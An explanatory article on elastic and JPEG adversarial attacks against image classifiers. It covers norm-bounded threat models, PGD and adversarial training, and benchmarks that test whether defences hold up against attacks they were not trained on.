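# Elastic and JPEG adversarial attacks, and testing whether image-classifier defences generalise to them

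## Norm-bounded defences and the case for testing on attacks they have not seen

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "black swan" or "espresso maker". It can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on pictures altered to fool it. The elastic attack alters a picture by warping it slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched. The JPEG attack changes the frequency coefficients in which the JPEG format stores an image. Most defences train a classifier to withstand small changes to an image's pixel values, and researchers use these two attacks mainly to test how much of that resistance extends to other kinds of change.

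### Threat models and norms

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The input need not resemble an original picture, though in most research it does. Studying such inputs requires a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker wants and knows. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a cat succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "dog". A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the model's outputs.

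Most of the literature uses a norm to limit how much an attacker can change a picture. The change is a list of numbers δ, one for each colour value of each pixel. A norm measures the size of this list as a single number, which must be no greater than ε, the perturbation size. Suppose a picture has only three values and the attacker changes them by +3, −4 and 0. The L∞ norm is the largest change, ignoring signs, which is 4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring signs, which is 7. The set of all pictures within ε of the original is called a norm ball.

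The three norms can give very different values for the same change to an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Raising every value by 1, which nobody would notice, gives an L∞ norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 388 and an L1 norm of 150,528. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 makes all three norms 255. This is why published attack sizes differ so much between norms. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used sizes up to 32 for L∞, 4,800 for L2 and 612,000 for L1. A change spread evenly over the image would move each value by about 12 at the L2 limit and about 4 at the L1 limit.

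### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

A white-box attacker can do much better than guess. Every classifier of this sort has a loss, a number that grows as the output fits the correct label less well, and the gradient of the loss tells the attacker which way to push each pixel value to make it grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this over and over. For an L∞ limit it runs as follows:

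1. Start from the clean image plus a random change inside the allowed range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and give the final image to the classifier.

With ε = 8, a value that started at 100 can rise to at most 108. A targeted attack runs the same loop but takes steps that lower the loss for the attacker's chosen label. The procedure also works on variables other than pixel values. The elastic attack runs it on displacements, and the JPEG attack runs it on frequency coefficients.

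PGD's reputation rests largely on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments with two datasets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), but it gave defenders a specific attack to train against.

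Their recipe for doing so is adversarial training, which they wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image with correct label y drawn from the data D, L for the loss, and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. Training solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, each training step uses PGD to generate new attacks on a batch of training images, then updates the weights on the attacked images.

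If the loss stays low at the true inner maximum, no change in the allowed set S fools the model. This is a strong guarantee, and Mądry and colleagues were right to advertise it, but it covers only S. The formula gives no reason to expect the model to classify an image correctly after a change outside S, even one that looks harmless to a person.

### Why norms became the default

Researchers had good reasons to use norm balls. The field began with the discovery that tiny, nearly invisible pixel changes could flip a classifier's answer, and a norm is the obvious way to make "tiny" precise. It also settles the correct label. If every picture very close to a photograph of a cat still shows a cat, a researcher can generate millions of test images without asking a person to label them. Gilmer and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced the norm-bounded problem in 2014 meant it as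 a toy problem, easy to evaluate, whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this account is partly first-hand. Mądry and colleagues also described fuller notions of visual similarity as an important direction for later work.

The toy problem then became the field's main focus. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may add a change of norm at most ε. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be bound by similar rules. They could not find a compelling example.

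The attackers they did find don't limit themselves to small changes to an existing image. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches get past automatic copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers accept the result. Spammers compose image attachments from scratch, so they have no original to resemble. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is much easier than computing a subtle pattern of stickers.

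A second complaint is that norms measure visible difference badly. Shifting a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel flips every value between 0 and 255. The L∞ norm of the change is 255, the largest possible, but a person sees the same stripes as before. Photographs are less extreme, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that for most images a one-pixel shift is subtle to the eye and large in any of these norms.

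Defenders cannot solve this problem simply by training with a larger ε, as an experiment in the same paper shows. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, at the time the best defence on that dataset, on images in which they had changed only background pixels. The model got every image wrong. The changes were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits, so no classifier could be right throughout it.

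The critique undermines the habit of treating one norm-bounded score as a measure of general robustness. It doesn't make norm-bounded research worthless, and Goodfellow added a note to the paper defending that work as basic research that may bear on security later.

### Attacks the defender has not seen

Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender has the great advantage of being able to collect examples and train on them. Often, however, the defender moves first. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers that were trained on real attacks, but only from the previous generation of ads.

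An unforeseen attack is one that was not used to design, train or tune the defence being tested. Kang and colleagues also require that a person would still give the attacked image its original label. Otherwise, an attack could replace a cat with a dog, and the classifier would be marked wrong for answering "dog".

A later team kept the title and rebuilt the benchmark. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, whose text in this form dates from October 2023, define unforeseen robustness as

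$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\; A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^{A}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Expected accuracy is an average over images x, with labels y, and attackers A drawn from a population 𝒜. Each attacker has its own set S of images that it can make from x. The term in the brackets is 1 if the classifier f labels every image in S correctly, and 0 otherwise. The defender may not use the attacks in the test population and must let the attacker compute gradients.

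Kaufmann and colleagues still require each attack to have a norm of at most ε, but they measure that norm on the attack's own variables rather than on the change in pixels. The averaging over attackers matters more. Suppose there are eight equally likely attackers, and a defence keeps 50% accuracy against seven of them and 0% against the eighth. Its expected accuracy is about 44%, but an attacker free to choose the method would beat it every time. The objective estimates how a defence will perform against a typical new attack from the population, and does not guarantee its performance against the worst one.

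### Why elastic and JPEG

Any attack that leaves an image's correct label unchanged could serve as a test, but few were practical in 2019. Kang and colleagues reviewed the alternatives to norm-bounded attacks and judged none suitable as a general test. Some relied on generative models, networks that synthesise images, which were unstable or worked only on simple images. One used a brute-force search over rotations and shifts. Others needed physical props, such as printed eyeglass frames, and so applied only to faces or road signs.

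The elastic and JPEG attacks avoid these problems. They work on any photograph, need no second network, and are differentiable, meaning that gradients flow from the classifier's loss back to the attack's variables, so PGD can optimise those variables. Using gradients makes the attacks much stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the gradient search in their October 2023 suite, which includes both attacks, with a random search of 1,000 tries per image. Average accuracy was 74.1% after the random search and 7.2% after the gradient search.

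People can also still recognise the attacked images, at least at moderate attack sizes. In the same edition, they picked the right label for 92.0% of elastic images and 93.4% of JPEG images, against 95.4% of clean ones. These figures cover only the medium sizes used in 2023. The 2019 works deliberately extended their size ranges until an attack either defeated adversarial training or began to confuse people, so images at the top of those ranges may be harder to recognise.

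Finally, a norm ball is a poor description of the changes either attack makes. The elastic attack moves content around, and near a sharp edge a shift of a fraction of a pixel can alter a pixel's value a lot. The JPEG attack departs less from a norm ball. Its transform is linear apart from a rounding step, so a limit on the coefficients also implies some limit on the pixels. But each coefficient controls a pattern spread over a whole patch of the image, which gives the set of allowed images a different shape from the L∞ ball that most defenders train on. Testing with a second norm would add less than testing with these attacks. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a plain-language account of the work, reports that L∞ and L2 tests give very similar information about a model.

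### Four versions of the test

Elastic and JPEG are the only attacks not bounded by a pixel norm that appear in all four versions of this line of work, which began with the transfer study of May 2019. The code for the August 2019 version, *advex uar* by Kang, Sun and colleagues, provides ten attacks, counting three variants of JPEG separately.

| Version | Attacks | Main score | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
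| Transfer study, May 2019 | 5 types: L∞, L2, L1, JPEG, elastic | accuracy for each pairing of model and attack | ImageNet-100 |
| August 2019 edition | 10: L∞, L2, L1, three JPEG variants, elastic, fog, Gabor, snow | UAR | ImageNet-100 |
| Second edition | 6 held out: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow, Gabor | mUAR | ImageNet-100, CIFAR-10 |
| October 2023 edition | 19, of which 8 form the core, elastic and JPEG among them | UA2 | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 |

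ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-100 keeps every tenth class, because adversarial training takes a lot of compute. UAR is a model's accuracy under an attack divided by the accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieves, and mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks. UA2 is a plain average of accuracies.

Numbers from different versions cannot be mixed, and a figure for either attack means little without its edition. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, scores 14.0 on the second edition's mUAR and 1.6 on the October 2023 edition's UA2. The drop reflects changes in the classes, attacks, attack sizes and formula. In the May 2019 study, an elastic ε of 0.25 was the weakest setting and limited how far each pixel could be displaced before smoothing. In the October 2023 edition, 0.25 is the medium setting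 and uses a different norm. The name "JPEG" also refers to more than one attack. OpenAI's August 2019 account recommends the variant with an L2 limit on the coefficients, whereas the second edition uses an L∞ limit.

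## Building the elastic attack

The elastic attack is based on stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). They start from the fact that a photographed object's appearance depends on lighting and material, which set how bright each point is, and on geometry, which sets where each point lands in the picture. Most earlier attacks changed only brightness, but stAdv moves the existing colours to slightly different places.

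### One displacement per pixel

For each pixel of the new image, the attack stores a displacement (Δu, Δv) from that pixel's position to the place in the original image where it gets its colour. With a displacement of (0, 2), the new pixel copies the colour two pixels to its right. Together, the displacements form a flow field. Because the lookup runs from the new image to the original, every new pixel gets exactly one colour and the warp leaves no holes.

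Displacements are rarely whole numbers, so the lookup point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then blends the four surrounding pixels, giving more weight to the nearer ones:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x_q\,\big(1-|u-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v-v_q|\big), \qquad (u,v) = (u_i+\Delta u_i,\; v_i+\Delta v_i)$$

Here x′ᵢ is the new value of pixel i, N(u,v) is the set of four neighbours around the lookup point, and x_q is the original value of neighbour q. If the pixel at row 10, column 20 has a displacement of 0.3 rows down and 0.6 columns right, its lookup point is row 10.3, column 20.6.

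| Neighbour (row, column) | Original value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 | 200 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 56.0 |
| 10, 21 | 40 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 16.8 |
| 11, 20 | 180 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 21.6 |
| 11, 21 | 60 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 10.8 |

The new value is 105.2, where the original pixel had 200.

PGD and similar methods also need to know how this value responds to a small change in the displacement. The formula gives that directly. For the sideways displacement, the slope is 0.7 × (40 − 200) + 0.3 × (60 − 180) = −148, so moving the lookup point another hundredth of a pixel to the right lowers the value by about 1.5. For the downward displacement, the slope is 0.4 × (180 − 200) + 0.6 × (60 − 40) = 4, which is almost nothing. Multiplying each slope by the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixel's value gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the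 displacement. (In a colour image, the same displacement applies to all three channels, and their contributions add up.)

The two slopes differ so much because the example sits on a vertical edge, bright on the left and dark on the right. In a patch of even blue sky, both slopes would be zero and a small displacement would change nothing. Warping attacks therefore change pixels mostly at edges. Xiao and colleagues found larger displacements near edges when they plotted their flow fields, and in a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike.

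### Why a tiny shift can be a large pixel change

If the left half of an image is black (0) and the right half is white (255), shifting the content by 0.3 of a pixel changes a single column of pixels by 0.3 × 255, or about 77. The L∞ norm of the change is then also about 77, more than twice the largest L∞ size, 32, that Kang and colleagues used in their transfer study. A person sees an edge with one grey column in it, and ordinary photographs contain many such edges.

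This change is less extreme when measured in the other norms. In a 224-by-224 colour image, the column holds 672 values, so the change has an L2 norm of about 1,980 and an L1 norm of about 51,000. Both are well below the largest sizes in the same study, 4,800 for L2 and 612,000 for L1. A warp that moves a few strong edges by a fraction of a pixel can therefore fall outside every L∞ ball that a defender trains on but inside a large L2 ball.

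Real attacks show the same pattern. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) built a different warping attack and ran it on ImageNet photographs. Against Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, it succeeded on 98.94% of the images the model had classified correctly. The largest displacement in a successful warp averaged 0.6 of a pixel, while the largest change in a pixel value averaged 0.20 of the full range, or about 52 on the 0–255 scale. Alaifari and colleagues give 2 on that scale as a common L∞ limit for ImageNet.

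### The original attack and its results

stAdv has no ε. It searches for the flow field f that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L_{adv}(x,f) + \tau\, L_{flow}(f)$$

The first term is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score of the attacker's chosen label. It stops at zero once the chosen label leads. The second term is a smoothness penalty. It adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, how far their displacements differ:

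$$L_{flow}(f)=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

If two neighbours both move two pixels to the right, the pair adds nothing to the penalty. If one moves two pixels and the other stays put, the pair adds 2. The constant τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05 in their main experiments, sets the penalty's weight. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. Once the chosen label scores highest, only the penalty is left to minimise, so the optimiser smooths out any bending the attack doesn't need.

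The penalty can break a naive implementation because the square root has no finite slope at zero, which is where a search from an unwarped image starts. The stadv software package, which implements the attack, adds a small constant under the root to avoid this. Users of the package must also choose how to pad the image border, since one choice discourages movement at the border and the other does not.

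The attack almost always worked against undefended models, with success rates of at least 99.95% on three MNIST models, and 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 models. To find out whether people notice the warps, Xiao and colleagues showed online workers an original photograph and its attacked version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. The 93 workers gave 2,740 answers and picked the attacked version 47.01% of the time, with a margin of 1.96 points. If people couldn't tell the images apart, the figure would be 50%, so they could only just tell the difference. But the question was about realism and the optimiser had kept the warps small, so we can infer little from the result about the much larger warps in later benchmarks.

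The results against defended models are harder to interpret. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, two standard pixel attacks succeeded on 22.8% and 21.4% of images, while stAdv succeeded on 49.19%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that warps are harder to defend against, which is probably right. But the pixel attacks had an L∞ limit of 8, and stAdv had no comparable limit. Some of the gap may therefore come from how much stAdv changes the image rather than from the kind of change it makes. The smoothness penalty doesn't rule this out, because it is zero when the whole image shifts sideways by any distance.

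A benchmark needs a hard limit so that every model faces the same set of allowed warps. Kaufmann and colleagues' design rule for their October 2023 attacks is that this set must not depend on which solution an optimiser finds for a softened version of the problem.

### The version used for testing

Kang and colleagues rebuilt the attack around such a limit in May 2019. They replaced the penalty with a fixed amount of smoothing. The attack no longer optimises the displacements V directly. It optimises a rougher field W, from which it computes V. For a 224-by-224 image, W holds 100,352 numbers, and the attack runs as follows:

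1. Fill W with random values between −ε and ε.
2. Smooth W to get V. Each displacement in V is a weighted average of the values of W in a 25-by-25 window, with weights that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of standard deviation σ = 3 pixels.
3. Warp the original image with V, using bilinear interpolation.
4. Compute the loss for a randomly chosen wrong label, and trace its gradient back through the warp and the smoothing to W.
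5. Move every value of W by ε/√steps in the direction that lowers this loss, where "steps" is the total number of steps planned.
6. Cut any value of W beyond ±ε back to ±ε, and return to step 2.

The attack warps the original image each time, so blur from repeated interpolation does not build up. The values of ε ran from 0.25 to 16, each double the last. ε limits each component of W separately, and averaging cannot produce a value larger than its largest input, so no pixel can move more than ε along either axis. At ε = 16, this limit is 7% of the image's width.

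With 30 steps, each step is 0.18 of ε, or about 1.5 pixels at ε = 8. With 100 steps, each is 0.8 of a pixel. Kang and colleagues chose this rule because it is optimal for a class of convex functions, where a search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best one overall. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the theory is only a guide here.

### What the smoothing does

Without smoothing, neighbouring pixels could take their colours from unrelated places. At ε = 8, each pixel could take its colour from anywhere in a 17-by-17 block, so the attack could scramble the picture as if it were seen through frosted glass. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the image bends but its details stay intact.

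How much of W survives depends on how far its values agree over a distance of several pixels. If every value of W is 8 in the same direction, every average is 8 and nothing is lost (apart from effects at the border). If W is a wave that repeats every λ pixels, smoothing multiplies its height by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). For σ = 3 and ε = 8 this gives:

| Pattern in W, with peaks at 8 | Displacement left in V, in pixels |
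|---|---|
| Same direction everywhere | 8 |
| Wave repeating every 50 pixels | 7.5 |
| Wave repeating every 20 pixels | 5.1 |
| Wave repeating every 10 pixels | 1.4 |
| Wave repeating every 5 pixels | under 0.01 |
| Independent random signs | 0.75 (typical) |

The figure for random signs follows from a short calculation. Let each value of W be +ε or −ε with equal chance, and let g_k be the smoothing weights, which sum to 1. The variance of a weighted sum of independent values is the sum of their variances times the squared weights:

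$$\mathrm{Var}(V)=\varepsilon^2\sum_k g_k^2\;\approx\;\varepsilon^2\int\!\!\int \left(\frac{e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2\sigma^2}}{2\pi\sigma^2}\right)^{2} da\,db=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\pi\sigma^2}$$

The typical displacement along one axis is the square root of this, ε/(2σ√π). With σ = 3 that is 0.094ε, or 0.75 of a pixel at ε = 8. It is this small because each displacement averages roughly 4πσ² ≈ 113 independent signs, which mostly cancel. If the values of W are instead spread evenly between −ε and ε, as they usually are in a random start, the typical displacement falls to about 0.43 of a pixel. The documentation for Kornia, an image-processing library with a random elastic warp for training data, includes the same warning that a larger sigma gives smaller displacements.

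A random field is therefore a poor substitute for an optimised one. With random signs, a displacement of half the allowed maximum at a given pixel is more than five standard deviations from the mean. A classifier that withstands random elastic warps at ε = 8 has mostly been tested on shifts of about one pixel, while the attack can shift pixels by up to eight.

Gradient search avoids the cancellation because backpropagation applies the same smoothing to the gradient. The gradient for each value of W is a weighted average of the gradients for nearby values of V. Adjacent values of W get nearly the same average, so they usually move in the same direction and their contributions to V add up.

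### A change of units in 2023

The October 2023 edition uses an L2 limit for the elastic attack and lists sizes of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, so these sizes are not on the 2019 scale. An L2 limit can apply to each pixel's displacement or to the whole displacement field, and software often measures displacements as fractions of the image's size instead of in pixels.

The elastic attack's size limit must either apply to each pixel separately or use a unit larger than a pixel. Suppose instead that 0.25, the medium size, limited the L2 norm of the whole displacement field in pixels. Smoothing cannot increase that norm, so with colour values between 0 and 1, bilinear interpolation would limit the L2 norm of the resulting pixel change to about 0.6. A ResNet-50 trained against L2 changes of size 5, about eight times as large, should lose little accuracy from such a change. Yet Kaufmann and colleagues report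 that its accuracy falls from 56.1% on clean images to 11.9% under the elastic attack. Anyone using these sizes in their own implementation will first need to check the released attack code to see which quantity the limit applies to.

### How far the search can be trusted

Kang and colleagues used 30 PGD steps per image when training models on the elastic attack, compared with 10 for the other PGD attacks. They explain that the elastic attack is harder to optimise, and they are not confident that even 30 steps optimise it fully. They used 100 steps for evaluation in the first edition and 200 in the second.

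The interpolation formula suggests one reason for the difficulty, which is that the gradient at each pixel depends only on the four neighbours around the current lookup point. It describes well the effect of moving that point another tenth of a pixel, but contains no information about the colours six pixels away, and the attack can move that far at ε = 8. A pixel attack doesn't have this problem, because adding 5 to a pixel's value always raises it by 5. If the search misses the worst warp, the model's measured accuracy is higher than its true accuracy within the allowed set.

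Experiments with simpler warps show how badly a gradient search can do. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, limited the attacker to rotating the whole image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about 10% of its size. Such an attack has only three variables, so they could try a full grid of 775 combinations and compare the result with a gradient search. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they report:

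| Search over rotations and shifts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 31.4% |

Two hundred gradient steps did no better than one random choice. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. Their attack also defeated defences against pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ changes classified 80% of clean images correctly, but only 6% after the grid search.

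This result may not hold for the elastic attack, which has 100,352 variables instead of three, so a search stuck in one direction has many others to try. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the false peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few variables. Across the October 2023 attacks, random search did far worse than gradient search, the reverse of what happened with rotations. But the elastic attack can also produce shifts and rotations. A uniform W shifts the whole image, and a W that grows steadily with distance from the centre rotates it. At ε = 8, the allowed set therefore includes, apart from the borders, all shifts of up to eight pixels along each axis and rotations of up to about four degrees. No grid can cover the full set, so nobody has an exact answer to check PGD against. A tester can at least start some runs from uniform shifts and see whether accuracy drops further.

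ADef, the attack of Alaifari and colleagues, looks for the smallest warp that changes the label instead of working with a fixed budget. In each round, it treats the gap between the correct label's score and a rival's as a linear function of the displacements, solves for the smallest field that would close the gap, smooths that field with a Gaussian filter and applies it. It then repeats the calculation on the warped image. On ImageNet it needed about four rounds. ADef gives a distance for each image, which helps show how close a model is to failing, whereas the elastic attack gives an accuracy at a chosen size. ADef also has a much easier target on ImageNet, because it aims for the label that the model already ranks second, while Kang and colleagues impose a random wrong label.

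ADef also shows why a success rate measured without a limit on the warps is weak evidence about a defence. Alaifari and colleagues tested ADef, and Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv, on the same small MNIST network. After the network was trained against PGD, ADef succeeded on 20.35% of images and stAdv on 28.13%. The two attacks had no shared limit on their warps, so the difference could come from the search, the size of the warps or the details of training.

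Later attacks have mostly kept the interpolation formula and changed other parts of the method. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) adds a term to stAdv's objective so that the warped image also misleads the tools that show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) extends flow fields to universal attacks, which apply one perturbation to many images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) warps an image's colour information, and *SSTA* (2023) confines the warp to a masked region. These variants hide the warp better or use it for another purpose, but they do not test whether a better search would find more damaging warps within Kang and colleagues' limits.

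## Building the JPEG attack

The JPEG attack alters the numbers used to rebuild an image from a JPEG file, rather than moving the image's colours to new places as the elastic attack does. Kang and colleagues devised the JPEG attack to test defences, using a technique that Shin and Song had developed to break a defence.

Researchers also use "JPEG" to name a defence and a corruption. In the defence, the classifier's owner compresses every incoming picture to try to remove an attacker's changes. In the corruption, compression lowers picture quality by a set amount, whatever the classifier. ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday corruptions, includes it, and the machine-learning toolkit YAMLE has an adapted version with several severity levels. The attack instead searches for the changes that do the most damage to one particular classifier. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the attack's changes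 at random, an ordinary ResNet-50 was still 74.3% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they optimised the changes.

### How JPEG stores an image

People see differences in brightness more finely than differences in colour, and they notice broad patches of light and dark more than fine texture. JPEG saves space by storing colour and fine texture less precisely. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, set out the steps that matter to an attacker:

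1. Convert each pixel's red, green and blue values to a brightness value Y and two colour values, Cb and Cr. Y is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. An orange pixel with values 200, 120 and 40 becomes Y = 134.8, Cb = 74.5 and Cr = 174.5.
2. Average Cb and Cr over squares of two by two pixels (chroma subsampling), and keep Y at full resolution. For a 224-by-224 image, this cuts 150,528 numbers to 75,264.
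3. Cut each of the three channels into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
4. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block, which turns its 64 values into 64 frequency coefficients.
5. Divide each coefficient by the matching entry in a quantisation table.
6. Round the result to the nearest whole number.

JPEG then packs these whole numbers into a file without further loss, so the attack can ignore this step. The decoder reverses the earlier steps by multiplying each whole number by its table entry, inverting the DCT, enlarging the two colour channels and converting the result to red, green and blue.

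The DCT describes a block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, and each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern. For a block B, the coefficient for vertical frequency u and horizontal frequency v is

$$C_{u,v}=\tfrac14\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}B_{x,y}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

where α(0) = 1/√2 and α is 1 for every other frequency. When u and v are both 0, the cosines equal 1 and the coefficient is eight times the block's average value. When both are 7, the pattern is close to a chessboard, with neighbouring pixels pushed in opposite directions. The transform loses nothing by itself, and it preserves the L2 norm, so a change of a given L2 size in the coefficients has the same L2 size in the block.

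The loss comes from dividing and rounding. The standard table for brightness gives a divisor for each pair of frequencies u and v, with the lowest frequency at the top left:

| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 | v = 5 | v = 6 | v = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| u = 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| u = 2 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
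| u = 3 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| u = 4 | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| u = 5 | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| u = 6 | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| u = 7 | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

A coefficient of 37 at the top left becomes 37/16 = 2.3125, which rounds to 2 and decodes to 32. At the bottom right, the same 37 becomes 0.37, which rounds to 0, and the pattern disappears from the image. A quality setting scales the whole table, doubling it at quality 25, leaving it unchanged at 50 and halving it at 75.

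Shin and Song's appendix has two misprints here. It gives α as 0 instead of 1 for the higher frequencies, which would erase almost everything. It also gives the last entry in the seventh row of the table as 10 instead of 101, the value used in the code of BasicSR, an image-restoration library.

### What one step of a coefficient does to the pixels

A quantised coefficient is a number of steps, and the table sets the step size. Adding 1 to the lowest-frequency coefficient of a brightness block adds 16 to the unquantised coefficient. That coefficient is eight times the block's average, so all 64 pixels become brighter by 2 grey levels, which is hard to see.

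Adding 1 to the highest-frequency coefficient adds 99. By the inverse transform, the pixel at position (x, y) then changes by

$$\frac{99}{4}\cos\frac{7(2x+1)\pi}{16}\,\cos\frac{7(2y+1)\pi}{16}$$

The cosines are at most 0.981 in size, so the largest change is 24.75 × 0.962, or about 24 grey levels. It occurs at the centre of the block, while the corner pixels change by only about 1. Other coefficients fall between these cases or slightly beyond them:

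| Coefficient raised by one step | Step size | Largest pixel change | Typical (root-mean-square) change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, average brightness | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth row, fifth column | 51 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Bottom right, finest pattern | 99 | 23.8 | 12.4 |
| Seventh row, sixth column, largest step | 121 | 27.4 | 15.1 |

An attack that allows every quantised coefficient the same number of steps therefore permits large pixel changes at the frequencies JPEG stores coarsely. Because the DCT preserves the L2 norm, moving all 64 brightness coefficients by one step gives a total squared pixel change equal to the sum of the squared table entries. That sum is 288,028, which is a root-mean-square change of about 67 grey levels per pixel. The 16 highest frequencies, in the bottom right quarter of the table, account for 57% of the total, and the 16 lowest, in the top left quarter, account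 for less than 2%.

Most defenders train on an L∞ limit, which allows some images the JPEG attack can't produce and excludes some that it can. One step of the JPEG attack's finest pattern changes some pixels by 24 levels, three times a common L∞ limit of 8. A pixel attack can change the colour of a single pixel, whereas the JPEG attack must change Cb or Cr for at least four pixels together because of the subsampling. An L2 limit on pixels is a somewhat closer match to the JPEG attack because it also permits a few large changes.

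### Getting a gradient through the rounding step

Every step of the JPEG pipeline has a usable gradient except rounding. If a coefficient goes from 2.31 to 2.32, the rounded value stays at 2, so the slope is zero. At 2.5 the rounded value jumps to 3, where the slope is undefined. So an attacker who backpropagates the classifier's loss through JPEG gets a gradient of zero for almost every image.

For a time, JPEG compression seemed to help defenders. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that it often undid small changes made by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, but not larger ones. A Georgia Tech group argued in *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* that attacks tend to change detail people cannot see, which JPEG is designed to discard. The group also proposed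 to "vaccinate" networks by retraining them on images compressed at several quality levels and combining their predictions.

These defences assume an attacker who takes no account of the compression. Shin and Song wanted to see what would happen if the attacker knew about it, so they replaced rounding with a function that has a slope:

$$\lfloor x\rceil_{\text{approx}}=\lfloor x\rceil+(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3$$

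Here ⌊x⌉ is x rounded to the nearest whole number. For 2.3125, the formula gives 2 + 0.3125³, or about 2.03, with a slope of 3 × 0.3125², or about 0.29. The output is never more than 0.125 from the rounded value. The slope is zero at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 near the halfway point, where a small change could make the coefficient round to a different whole number. The function still jumps by 0.75 at the halfway point. The gradient does not include that jump, so it gives the direction in which to push a coefficient but underestimates the effect of crossing it.

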